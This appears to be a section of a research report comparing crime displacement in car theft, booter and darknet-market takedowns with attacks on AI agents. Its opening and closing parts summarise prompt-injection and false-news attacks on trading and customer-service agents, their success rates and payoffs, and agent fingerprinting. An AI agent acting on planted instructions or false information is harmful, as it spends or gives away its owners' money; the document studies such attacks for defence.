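### Trading agents and customer-service agents

The tests so far measure the effort an attack takes but not its reward. Two studies of agents that handle money come closer to estimating what an attack is worth in money, but neither measured what an attacker would earn.

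Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, attacked a simple agent that reads news and trades shares. Injected instructions changed its decision 14% of the time, while false news containing no instructions changed it 62% of the time. Wang and Saxena explain that a stray instruction rarely displaces the agent's goal, but the agent has been told to act on news, so it acts on false news too. Only the first attack is prompt injection in the strict sense. An attacker who could use either method would probably choose false news, and training the model to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't help much against that.

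Generating the text for such an attack costs less than a cent, and posting it is practically free. In a simulation using two months of real prices, one false report led an agent with $20,000 to spend to place about $16,000 of trades. The agent buys shares for its owner, so to profit, the attacker has to trade ahead of the agents and benefit when their orders move the price. Wang and Saxena estimate this profit at roughly $10 per agent, and less for large companies' shares.

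If opening the necessary accounts cost $200, the attacker would need 20 agents to act on the report, which means about 32 would have to read it at a success rate of 62%. The attack itself takes almost no effort. Most of the risk comes from trying to collect the money, because brokers normally know who their customers are and a trade placed just before a false report leaves a record.

Average success also varied more by stock (34% to 87%) than by type of false information (51% to 79%). Much of the difference between stocks seems to come from what the agent was planning, since it was easier to mislead when it planned to hold (68%) than when it planned to buy (48%). Routine activity theory usually treats suitability as a fairly lasting property of a target, like the weight of a television, but a trading agent's suitability can change from one day to the next.

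Most of these trials used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. The way researchers present an attack can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when Wang and Saxena labelled the false item as adversarial and put it at the end. It changed its decision 46% of the time when they placed the same material among ordinary headlines without the label, which a real attacker wouldn't supply.

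Customer-service agents can give money away directly by granting refunds or upgrades that customers aren't entitled to. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 manipulative messages for ten kinds of service and tried them on five models. These are direct injections, since the attacker is the customer. The messages succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support and 28% against a hotel front desk. The rate was 13% to 17% for banks, car dealers and shopping hotlines, and 2% to 6% for housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplaces.

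At these rates, an attacker needs about two attempts for an airline and up to 50 for the hardest service. A concession from that service would have to be worth 28 times as much as one from the airline to give the same return per attempt. Zhang doesn't estimate what the concessions are worth, so we can't tell whether any of them is worth that much more. Zhang also leaves out the risk to the attacker. A passenger who talks an airline's agent into a refund has usually booked under their own name, and the airline can reverse the refund or ban them.

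The ranking of services is also tentative. There were only about ten messages per service, so airlines may look bad because of how Zhang wrote those messages or the airline's rules. Zhang scored only the first reply, using two language models as judges, and the agents had no tools for paying anyone. A success means that the agent agreed to something, but a real company might still require a person to approve it.

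### Targets that the testers didn't choose

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers chose which agent to attack. The success rates can go into the expected-gain formula, but they can't show whether criminals would choose the agent that the formula ranks first. The tests also can't show displacement, because a tester assigned to one agent doesn't switch to another when the first gets harder to hijack.

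Gray Swan's competition comes closest to an exception, since entrants could switch freely between models and scenarios. Most of the models attracted similar numbers of people, between 130 and 160. But the organisers had hidden the models' names and made the default choice effectively random, so entrants couldn't target a famous product or avoid one with a reputation for being difficult. The rewards came from the prize pool and didn't depend on what an agent could access. Entrants also didn't risk arrest or have to give up income from phishing to take part.

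A criminal's choice of target depends partly on things that attack success rates don't measure. A tester could have estimated how many attempts it takes to trick Grok into posting a transfer order, but that estimate would not have included how much money was in its wallet.

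## Displacement in burglary, car theft and other physical crime

Researchers can observe displacement only where offenders can change targets and somebody records what they do next. Nobody has such a record for attacks on AI agents, but police forces and insurers have kept one for burglary and car theft for decades. It covers several occasions when a government or manufacturer suddenly made some cars much harder to steal than others.

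According to Geoffrey Barnes, the objection that prevention only moves crime around comes from "hydraulic" theories, in which offenders are almost compelled to offend, so blocking one opportunity sends them to the next. Barnes also mentions some support for this idea from research that found offenders to be mobile, flexible and willing to commit several kinds of crime.

Cornish and Clarke gave the standard reply in 1987, drawing on the rational choice perspective. They argued that each kind of crime has its own "choice-structuring properties", meaning its opportunities, its rewards, and the skill, effort and risk it involves. Someone who can no longer commit one crime will switch if another offers similar rewards for similar skills and risks, and may give up if none does. A joyrider who can't start a modern car may take an older one, but probably won't turn to cheque fraud. Hesseling's 1994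 review, *Displacement*, adds that offenders are more likely to switch to targets they already know.

If crime is hydraulic, nearly every prevented offence should reappear somewhere. Cornish and Clarke's view instead leads us to expect that only some will be replaced, by offences that closely resemble the ones prevented.

### How often evaluations find displacement

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers made the broadest count, reviewing 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that included 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

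The 26% is a share of checks, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center advises using the results only as a general guide. Evaluations contributed between five and six checks on average, so a few thorough ones could have had a large effect on the figure. Guerette and Bowers could compare the overall gains and losses in only 13 studies. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

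Police who concentrate on a few streets might also just push offenders into nearby ones. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, pooled the evaluations that had enough data. On average, crime fell where the police had concentrated and didn't rise significantly nearby.

Most of these evaluations looked for displacement only as an afterthought, using whatever crime records were available. In 2006, David Weisburd and colleagues published a study designed specifically to measure it. They chose two places in Jersey City, New Jersey, with busy street markets in drugs and prostitution. Police cracked down on both but left the surrounding blocks alone, while observers carried out more than 6,000 twenty-minute observations in the targeted and neighbouring areas. Crime did not move to the neighbouring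 blocks, which tended to improve. Interviews suggested that moving had drawbacks for dealers and prostitutes, who would lose regular customers and might intrude on someone else's territory. However, two markets in one city are a small sample, and burglars may move more readily because they have no regular customers to lose.

### Measuring how much crime moved

Counting how often displacement occurs doesn't tell a police force whether a project was worthwhile. In 2003 Bowers and Johnson proposed a measure that does, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses three areas: A, where the measure was introduced; B, a neighbouring area that offenders might move to; and C, a control area that should show what would have happened anyway. Crime in A and B is first divided by crime in C, and then:

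> WDQ = (change in B/C) ÷ (change in A/C)

Suppose a town fits better locks in one district (A). Burglaries there fall from 200 to 132 a year, while burglaries in the adjacent district (B) rise from 100 to 132 and those in the control area (C) rise from 1,000 to 1,100. A/C falls from 0.20 to 0.12, a change of −0.08, and B/C rises from 0.10 to 0.12, a change of +0.02. The WDQ is therefore 0.02 / −0.08 = −0.25.

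The same result is easier to see in numbers of burglaries. The control area's 10% rise suggests that, without the locks, the treated district would have had 220 burglaries and the district next door 110. The project therefore prevented 88 burglaries in the treated district, while the district next door had 22 extra. A quarter of the prevented burglaries moved, and the town still had 66 fewer than it would have had without the locks.

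A quotient above 0 means the neighbouring area improved too, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Above 1, the neighbouring area improved more than the treated area. Between −1 and 0, displacement cancelled out part of the benefit. At −1 it cancelled out all of it, and below −1 the project added more crime nearby than it prevented in the treated area.

These interpretations hold only if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control. If it rose, a positive quotient means both areas got worse. The quotient is also unstable when the project had almost no effect, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

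### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

Car theft provides some of the best evidence on displacement because new security devices often arrive on a fixed date and only on certain vehicles. Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* compares what happened when different countries introduced these locks.

West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars and on all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961, and on those already on the road by the end of June 1962. Manufacturers chose a lock that stops the steering wheel from turning. In 1963, the first full year in which every car had one, there were 20% fewer vehicle thefts than in 1960. Thefts later rose again, but the number of thefts and the number of vehicles both nearly doubled between 1969 and 1980, so the risk to the average vehicle hardly changed.

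Older accounts often give a much larger fall of 63%, which Webb attributes to a mistake. The German police included motorcycles in their car theft figures before 1963 and counted them separately afterwards, so researchers had compared thefts of cars and motorcycles with thefts of cars alone. Nobody can now say how much car theft fell in the first two years.

Some thieves may have switched to mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70% of all vehicle thefts by 1980. Most were small mopeds, and the slowest ones were exempt from the rule. But the locks may also have worked badly on two-wheeled vehicles. Handlebars give a thief more leverage than a steering wheel, and a thief can push a locked moped away by lifting its front wheel. Thefts of motorcycles and mopeds dropped sharply in the 1980s after Germany introduced a helmet law, presumably because a thief without a helmet would be conspicuous.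 Webb found no sign that those thieves went back to cars.

Britain introduced steering locks about ten years after Germany, through a voluntary agreement that covered only new cars. National vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969, the last year before the locks. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) used a London sample to examine whether the locks had reduced theft or displaced it. Webb's account of the research suggests that they did both. New cars fell from 20.9% of vehicle thefts to 5.1%, while the risk to older cars without the locks nearly doubled. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since car theft had been rising before the locks arrived.

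In 1973 only 37% of London's cars had steering locks, and researchers expected casual theft to decline once most cars did. Something like this seems to have happened. Between 1980 and 1990 the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose only from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles, while the rate of theft from inside vehicles more than doubled. The share of stolen cars that police never recovered also rose, which suggests the locks deterred joyriders more than professionals.

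### A hidden tracker and an advertised one

LoJack is a radio transmitter, about the size of a deck of cards, that installers hide in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. The transmitter doesn't make the car harder to steal, and in the United States nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one.

This secrecy makes LoJack useful for studying diffusion of benefits, because thieves can't tell which cars to avoid. Ayres and Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available and that other crimes didn't change appreciably. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of their working paper, reports that car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area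 after LoJack arrived. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three units installed in central cities prevented one theft a year, and that most of the benefit went to people who hadn't bought one.

These effects are surprisingly large, given that only about 2% of cars had the device five years after it went on sale. *Lojack*, a set of lecture notes on the study, suggests why such a small share might be enough. A "chop shop", which dismantles stolen cars for parts, handles many cars a year, and a single hidden transmitter can lead the police to it. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a shop that takes in 50 stolen cars has a 78% chance of receiving at least one, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. LoJack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.

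According to the lecture notes, crime was changing rapidly during the period, so some of the decline in the three cities might have happened without LoJack. Ayres and Levitt compared 57 large cities between 1981 and 1994 and accounted for differences in policing and local economies, but they couldn't assign LoJack to cities at random.

In Mexico, Ford bought exclusive rights to the same device, LoJack, and fitted it at no charge to certain new models in only four states. Its dealers told the public which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, measured the effect using insurers' records of individual thefts. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year, while thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by 22 a year. About 18% of the prevented thefts had therefore moved to other states. If thefts in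 a control area had stayed constant, the WDQ would be −0.18.

The pattern fits Cornish and Clarke's argument well. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, where the risk to the same models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase for other models, even in the states that had LoJack, and he suggests this is because much of the demand was for parts. Someone who needs a door for a particular Ford can't use one from a Volkswagen, so the thief looks for the same Ford across the state line. A thief who needed a getaway car would have taken a different model nearby.

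After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 annually to keep the service, and only about 60% did. Thieves could no longer tell which of these Fords the police could track, but they avoided them almost as much as before. The reduction in theft risk was 51% in the first year and 44% in the second. Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, or a 60% chance of choosing a tracked car may have deterred them nearly as much as certainty, which would agree with the American results.

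### Engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right key, even if a thief connects the ignition wires by hand. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with immobilisers rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compared Dutch car thefts from 1995 to 2008 by model and year of manufacture, because theft risk changes with a car's age and a simple comparison of old and new cars would be misleading. Cars with immobilizers were stolen less often, but for the first ten years a substantial amount of theft moved to older cars. After subtracting that displacement, they estimated that immobilizers had cut car theft by about 50%. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser*, the estimate is 40%, or one theft prevented for every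 34 cars fitted.

A passer-by can't see an immobiliser, but a Dutch thief could make a good guess about which cars had one, based on their age. The thief could estimate a car's age from its appearance or from its number plate, because Dutch plates run in sequence.

Some thieves began stealing the keys first, from homes, changing rooms and jackets in restaurants. This took more time and carried more risk than hot-wiring. Thieves took about ten years to learn to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the key, which required technical knowledge that casual thieves usually lacked. Van Ours and Vollaard found no evidence that thieves moved to related crimes such as motorcycle theft.

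Other countries had similar experiences. Australia required immobilisers in new cars from July 2001, and *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) found that thefts of new cars fell and theft shifted toward older ones. The UK Home Office's *Reducing criminal opportunity* compares countries where immobilisers became standard at different rates. According to Russell Webster's summary, immobilisers had a limited effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but theft dropped markedly once most cars had them.

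### Coverage and visibility

| Measure | Cars protected | Could thieves tell which? | Result | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks, West Germany | All cars | Yes, every car had one | 20% fewer vehicle thefts in 1963 than in 1960 | Possibly to mopeds and motorcycles |
| Steering locks, Britain | New cars only | Largely, from the car's age | New cars fell from 20.9% to 5.1% of thefts | Risk to older cars nearly doubled |
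| LoJack, United States | About 2% after five years | No | Car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available | No appreciable change in other crimes |
| LoJack, Mexico | Certain new Fords in four states | Yes, from the model and state | 48% fewer thefts of protected cars | 18% of prevented thefts, to the same models elsewhere |
| Immobilisers, Netherlands | All new cars | Largely, from age and number plate | About 40% fewer car thefts overall | Substantial, to older cars, for ten years |

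Displacement was clearest where thieves could easily find an unprotected car that served the same purpose. In Britain, they only had to choose an older one. In West Germany, every car was protected within a year of the new rule, so thieves had no easier cars to steal. Webb cites the view that this sudden, complete protection destroyed a "car theft culture", meaning that would-be thieves no longer had easy cars to learn on.

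Thieves can switch to unprotected cars only if they can tell which cars have LoJack. Otherwise, they face some risk with every car. The American and Mexican results are the best comparison because the device was the same. Other things differed, including the police, the market for stolen parts and the researchers' methods, so hidden protection is the most likely explanation for the different results but not the only possible one.

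The other rows compare devices that deter thieves in different ways. Steering locks and immobilisers increase the effort of stealing a car, so a thief notices them at the kerb. LoJack increases the risk of being caught afterwards, when the car is on its way to a buyer. Hiding a steering lock would achieve little, since a thief would find it as soon as he tried to drive off and could try the next car.

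### Displacement that researchers can miss

Evaluators usually check only a few neighbouring streets and a few similar crimes, so they will record a success even if burglars move to another town or take up shoplifting. Hesseling reports that several criminologists think it may be impossible to confirm how much displacement occurs, because offenders can change place, time, method and offence all at once.

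National studies partly answer this objection. Van Ours and Vollaard's estimate covers car theft throughout the Netherlands, so it would still include thefts by someone who moved from Amsterdam to Rotterdam. Distance also seems to discourage offenders, at least in Mexico, where theft showed no statistically significant increase beyond the nearest third of states. Reviewers who examined 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than crime hot spots concluded that displacement was uncommon in those areas too.

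Another problem is that displacement is hard to detect when crime counts are small. Suppose a project prevents 25 burglaries and every one of them moves to a neighbouring district that normally has 200 a year. Chance alone could easily move that district's total by 28 in either direction, so the evaluators would probably report no significant displacement even though displacement was complete.

In the Mexican study, Gonzalez-Navarro's best estimate is that thefts of other models in the states without LoJack rose by 42 a year, but the margin of error runs from about 54 fewer to 138 more. Including those 42 thefts would raise displacement from 18% to 54%. For other models in the LoJack states, he estimates 298 fewer thefts, with a range from about 760 fewer to 165 more. All 119 prevented thefts could have moved to other models in either group of states, and the study could not have detected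 it.

An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded that almost all the prevented thefts had moved to nearby states. Most of the displaced thefts in the draft were of other car models, with about 80 extra a year in adjoining states alone, compared with 21 extra thefts of the LoJack models. The published version uses a different statistical model and slightly different data, and it no longer shows a clear increase in thefts of other car models. The finding that thieves looked for the same Fords across the state line appears in both versions and seems fairly secure, more so than the claim that only 18% of thefts moved.

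Pooling many studies reduces the role of chance. Across the combined results, Guerette and Bowers found diffusion about as often as displacement. If most evaluations had missed real displacement nearby because their samples were small, the combined results should still have leaned toward an increase in neighbouring areas. Pooling can't detect displacement to places that none of the studies examined.

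Displacement can also distort the comparison researchers use to measure success. If two groups of cars have 100 thefts each, and a new lock on one group moves 20 thefts to the other, the totals become 80 and 120. The lock then appears to have cut thefts by 33% relative to the control group, although there are still 200 thefts overall. Farrell found in *The Great American Car Crime Decline* that thefts of American cars with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group. Some of that gap could be displacement into the matched group, but not all of it, because the national theft rate also fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided the problem by comparing each group of cars with its own past, which works only if nothing else changed the trend at the same time.

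The evidence on switching between offences is the weakest. In the US, rates of other crimes didn't change appreciably after LoJack was introduced, but a few hundred former car thieves would be hard to spot in a large city's shoplifting figures. In Mexico, convictions for theft rose by about 10% in the LoJack states, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. It might mean that car thieves had turned to other kinds of theft or just that LoJack helped the police to catch them, and Mexican records weren't detailed enough for Gonzalez-Navarro to tell which.

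## Displacement in online crime

If travel is the main limit on displacement in street crime, nearly every attack prevented online should reappear elsewhere. A Mexican car thief who wanted a Ford without a tracker had to go to another state, but an online offender can reach a victim on another continent as easily as one next door, and software can repeat the attack thousands of times.

Attack totals alone can't show whether offenders were displaced or stopped. If attacks fall after a police operation and recover a month later, the same offenders may have found new targets or suppliers, or switched to another method. Or they may have stopped for good while newcomers took their place. The totals could look the same in each case, so researchers need data that track individual offenders, such as usernames, customer accounts or payment records.

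### Websites that sell attacks

The best before-and-after data come from police action against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a victim's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. One common use is to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police can't protect every gamer's connection, so they target the sellers. Displacement here mostly means that customers move from one seller to another.

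In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domain names and announced three arrests. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy servers, which attackers try to bounce traffic off, to count attacks. They then compared the count with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. Four years later, police in several countries seized many more sites in two waves. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues studied these seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), using four separate sets of attack records.

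| Operation | Services taken offline | Fall in attacks | Duration | What happened to the sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 7 | About 32% | 10 weeks | One survivor ended up with about 60% of the market |
| December 2022 | 48 | 20% to 40% | At most about 6 weeks | 25 returned, and small new sites opened |
| May 2023 | 11 | No clear fall | – | All 11 returned |

A fall of a third for ten weeks amounts to about three weeks' worth of attacks, assuming customers didn't make up for the missed attacks later. The figure for December 2022 is at most two and a half weeks' worth, and may be too high because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sets of records also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

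The difference between 2018 and 2022 may also be smaller than it looks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a blog post by researchers who worked on the 2018 study, puts the 2018 recovery time at about six weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic records from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction in 2018.

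Many of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, half of them within 19 hours and usually under a nearly identical name. The revived sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had, yet the number of attacks recovered within weeks. The recovery came from small new sites, and Vu and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those sites' customers had used the old ones. The two largest booters had escaped both waves, but they didn't absorb the lost business as the survivor had in 2018.

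Police redirected the seized sites to a page that the researchers hosted, so the researchers could see who was still trying to visit. About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses that reached the page had tried more than one seized site. Those customers evidently knew of several sellers and could switch easily, though an IP address only roughly corresponds to one person.

The same records show that automation can slow displacement. One customer's software kept sending attack orders to a seized site for months. The customer was probably a reseller who hadn't noticed the site was gone. A person who had to log in to place each order would have found out within a day.

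The capacity of the remaining services can also limit displacement online, a constraint that doesn't apply to a burglar who moves to the next street. Collier and colleagues observed that smaller booters sometimes stopped working properly when a larger one closed, because they couldn't handle the influx of customers.

The clearest evidence that some people simply didn't offend comes from an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in the UK who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on US targets grew faster than before. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues infer that the advertisements mainly put off new customers, but they had to assume that attackers and victims tend to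 live in the same country because the decoy servers record only the victims.

The agency later set up fake booters that displayed a warning to anyone who registered. The fake sites resemble the hidden tracker in American cars, since customers can't tell which sellers are safe. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months. Forum users seemed more afraid of arrest than five years earlier, but nobody has separated the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures and arrests.

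### Vendors after a market closes

Researchers can follow individuals better on darknet markets, hidden websites where vendors sell drugs and other illegal goods. A vendor has a username and usually a PGP key, a cryptographic code that proves messages come from the same person. The vendor's reputation is attached to both and takes time to build.

In July 2017 the FBI took down AlphaBay, a leading darknet market. Dutch police had secretly taken control of another market, Hansa, and were waiting for AlphaBay's users to move there. Hansa's sales more than doubled in the following week, and then the police closed it too. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (University of Sydney, 2017) estimates that total sales across all markets returned to their previous level in less than a month. The timing is approximate because the estimate relies on buyers' reviews, which often appear days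 or weeks after a sale.

Many users went to Dream Market, which became the new leading market. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* (van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues) reports that its user base nearly doubled in eight months, to almost 16,000, with a steep influx in July. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) covers 220 vendors who registered there during the operation or shortly after. Few simply moved their business there after Hansa closed. Some changed their username or key, and many started again with no reputation.

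The Next Web (2017) reported that 54% of the vendors who moved to Dream Market from the closed markets had kept both their username and their key, and that new identities became much more common after police revealed the trap. The operation therefore seems to have made vendors lose more by moving, because those who no longer trusted their old identity had to give up the customers attached to it.

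It also made vendors harder to study. A vendor who discards both the username and the key looks like a newcomer, and researchers can't tell a vendor who has hidden well from one who has quit. These records therefore show displacement best among the least careful offenders. Court records don't make up for this. Edwards and colleagues found too few cybercrime prosecutions to support general conclusions, especially about skilled offenders.

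### Changing methods

Payment records can show whether the same customers adopt a new method. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the sites began asking for Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite a study which found that at one booter, vDOS, only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Paying in Bitcoin isn't difficult, so this suggests that a little extra effort can deter many casual offenders. However, the other 89% may have gone to a different booter or opened a new account, and vDOS probably remained profitable.

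Attackers also changed technique after the 2018 seizures. Attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers levelled off, but the booters' own attack counts kept growing from March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that sellers had moved to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic directly and which the decoy servers can't detect. Anyone using only the decoy servers would have counted the levelling off as prevention.

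Chip cards are probably the best-known example of this kind of displacement. A chip makes a bank card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen number into a website, so fraudsters had good reason to move from counterfeit cards to remote purchases. Measuring the move requires annual loss figures for both kinds of fraud, from before the chips arrived until well afterwards.

Totals for a single year measure only the size of the remaining problem. For 2012, the UK reported about €299 million in losses from remote card purchases, and France reported €160 million in online payment fraud. Even figures for every year would leave some doubt about the cause, because online shopping was growing over the same period. Remote fraud would probably have increased even if none of the criminals who copied cards had moved into it.

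### How banking malware chose its targets

None of these cases shows how attackers choose among organisations with different defences. The closest evidence concerns Zeus, a malicious program that infected people's computers and activated when they visited their bank's website. Each group of attackers gave its copies of Zeus a configuration file, which listed the websites to target and contained code for altering those websites' pages. The files therefore record what attackers intended, information that most studies of online crime lack.

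Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues analysed about 11,000 of these files from 2009 to early 2013 in *Why Them?* (2014). The files listed 2,412 website domains, and about 15% of the domains accounted for 90% of the attacks. Attackers targeted 88 of the domains throughout the four years, but dropped 1,108 within four weeks. The researchers interpret the short attacks as trial and error, in which attackers test a new target and abandon it if it doesn't pay.

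Only 175 of roughly 6,500 American financial institutions appeared in the files, but these included 48 of the 50 largest. Among those 50, the amount of money on deposit explained only about a quarter of the variation in how heavily attackers targeted them. This partly supports the prediction that attackers choose popular targets first, since a bank apparently had to be fairly large to be targeted. Above that size, the number of attacks depended mostly on something else, which the study couldn't identify.

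The concentration of attacks also fits the model of target choice, but attackers may not have made all those choices separately. Hutchings and Clayton, in *Configuring Zeus* (2017), read 65 messages from nine criminal forums and found people sharing, selling, trading and stealing configuration files. In the earliest exchange, somebody asked for a file and received a list of 162 targets the same day. Dozens of groups could therefore attack a bank because one person had put it on a list. On average, the code for each attack on a web address was more than 90% similar to the code for the one before.

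Attacks did not surge after somebody leaked the source code of the Zeus malware in 2011, although several security companies predicted they would. An average of 48 new groups of infected computers appeared each month before the leak, compared with 33 afterwards. The number of domains under attack stayed at around 600 a month, even though about 119 of them were new each month.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suspect that the limit was the supply of money mules. If so, cheap injection kits may not produce many more thefts either, unless criminals find easier ways to cash out. But the number of domains is an imperfect measure of theft, since attackers could have stolen more from the same banks.

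A shortage of mules would also affect displacement. A bank that made its own accounts harder to rob would leave the mules free to work on thefts from other banks. One multinational bank instead delayed blocking the fraudulent transfers it detected, tracking each one until it had identified the mule. If this worked, attackers would have had fewer mules to use against any bank. Nobody seems to have measured whether other banks benefited.

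### Distance without travel

Many booter operators needed a day to get a new web address after a seizure, whereas Dutch car thieves took about ten years to learn to defeat engine immobilisers. This is not a fair comparison of how fast online offenders and car thieves recover, because an immobiliser stays in the car and a seizure happens once. A seizure is more like a police crackdown on a street drug market, and the crackdown in Jersey City didn't push crime into the neighbouring blocks.

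It is much harder to say whether a larger share of crime is displaced online than offline. The seizures affected booters worldwide, so there was no untouched control area from which to calculate a displacement quotient. A total that returns to its old level could mean complete displacement, or it could mean that new customers replaced those who left.

There is better evidence that online offenders don't move freely. After the 2018 seizures, attacks on American targets fell by 49%, while attacks on French targets barely changed, possibly because French-speaking customers had their own sellers. The longest reduction, of about 30% for 13 weeks, came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed a section for booter advertisements in October 2016. Customers could still have bought attacks elsewhere, but sellers had become harder to find and compare.

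Vendors also follow familiar routes. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) found that vendors' earlier movements between markets predicted where they would go before and after a police operation. In *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, Waldner and Møller (2024) examined 83 Swedish vendors who lost their national market, Flugsvamp 3.0. The vendors rejected its successor and moved to a German-run market. Those with more sales per day tended to move in a different order from the rest, and others followed the choices of high-status vendors.

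Online crime therefore seems to have neighbourhoods, but they are defined by language, trust and past dealings. Ife and colleagues propose defining an online place by its location, state and function. Under that definition, researchers looking for displaced attacks should check sites that serve the same function as the protected one, wherever their servers are.

### Comparison with prompt injection

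Each case shares some features with prompt injection, but none is a close match.

| Case | Similar to prompt injection | Different from prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Booters | Cheap rented tools that need little skill | Police closed sellers and left the targets as they were |
| Darknet markets | Sellers depend on shared platforms and can reopen elsewhere | Vendors lose customers and reputation when they move |
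| Zeus | Attackers copy code and target lists, and need a way to cash out | Attackers must first infect the victim's computer and write code for each bank's pages |
| Chip cards | A defence blocks one method and leaves others open | Defenders have to replace physical cards and payment terminals |

Zeus is probably the most useful comparison, because its users chose among many institutions and could easily add another to their list. An injection is even easier to copy to new targets, because Zeus code had to match the layout of a particular bank's pages, while the same sentence can sometimes fool agents that do quite different jobs.

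Shared platforms could help defenders, though. The banks that Zeus targeted changed their websites separately, whereas one update to a shared model could force attackers to look for agents built on a different model.

The booter cases are least informative about whether attackers switch victims. A customer who wants to knock a particular opponent out of a game will look for another seller when one closes, but has no reason to attack a stranger instead. A thief who plants an injection to collect small payments could switch victims, because it doesn't matter to the thief whose agent pays.

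## Does hardening one agent move attacks to another?

Suppose a company hardens its shopping agent, and a thief who was planting fake payment requests for it gives up. If the thief then goes after another company's agent, the first company is safer but the amount of crime hasn't changed. For every prevented attack to reappear like this, four things have to be true:

1. Attackers can tell hardened agents from others.
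2. Comparable agents are available at a similar cost.
3. Attackers put in the same total effort even when it pays less.
4. The protection stays with the one deployment.

Nobody seems to have tracked whether attackers move from one agent to another, so the evidence for each premise is indirect. If a premise is only partly true, some attacks may still move, but probably not all.

### Can attackers recognise a hardened agent?

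A website can often identify which product is visiting it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website and had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum, 1,000 times each. The agents scrolled differently, and some pasted text into forms while others typed it with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier trained on these differences could tell the agents from one another and from 56 students with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) Technical details of the browser alone gave a score of about 0.8.

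Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents with 100% accuracy from network traffic and behaviour combined, but their F1 score was just above 0.6 after only three requests. An attacker who wants to show different text to different agents may have to choose which text to show that early, before the agent has typed or scrolled much.

Both studies identify which product an agent is, but not how well it is protected. Two companies might use the same browsing agent, with only one requiring a person to approve payments. The method also works only on a site the attacker controls. An attacker who emails an agent, or plants text in a review on another company's site, usually can't watch the agent read it. They learn how well the agent is protected by seeing whether the attack works.

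So far, most people who plant prompt injections don't seem to target particular products. In more than 95% of the HTTP header injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, the header's name referred to AI or language models in general, and headers that named a vendor were rare. But few of these people were trying to steal anything, and thieves have more reason to be selective.

### Are comparable agents available?

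For common tasks, attackers probably have plenty of weaker agents to choose from. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested twelve models in agents that could take real actions and found only a few robust. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and robustness seemed to depend heavily on how each developer had trained its model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested four agents and found at least one serious weakness in each, such as letting an attacker read other users' sessions. Attacks that beat a strong model also often work on weaker ones, so an attacker who switches to a weaker agent may not need a new attack.

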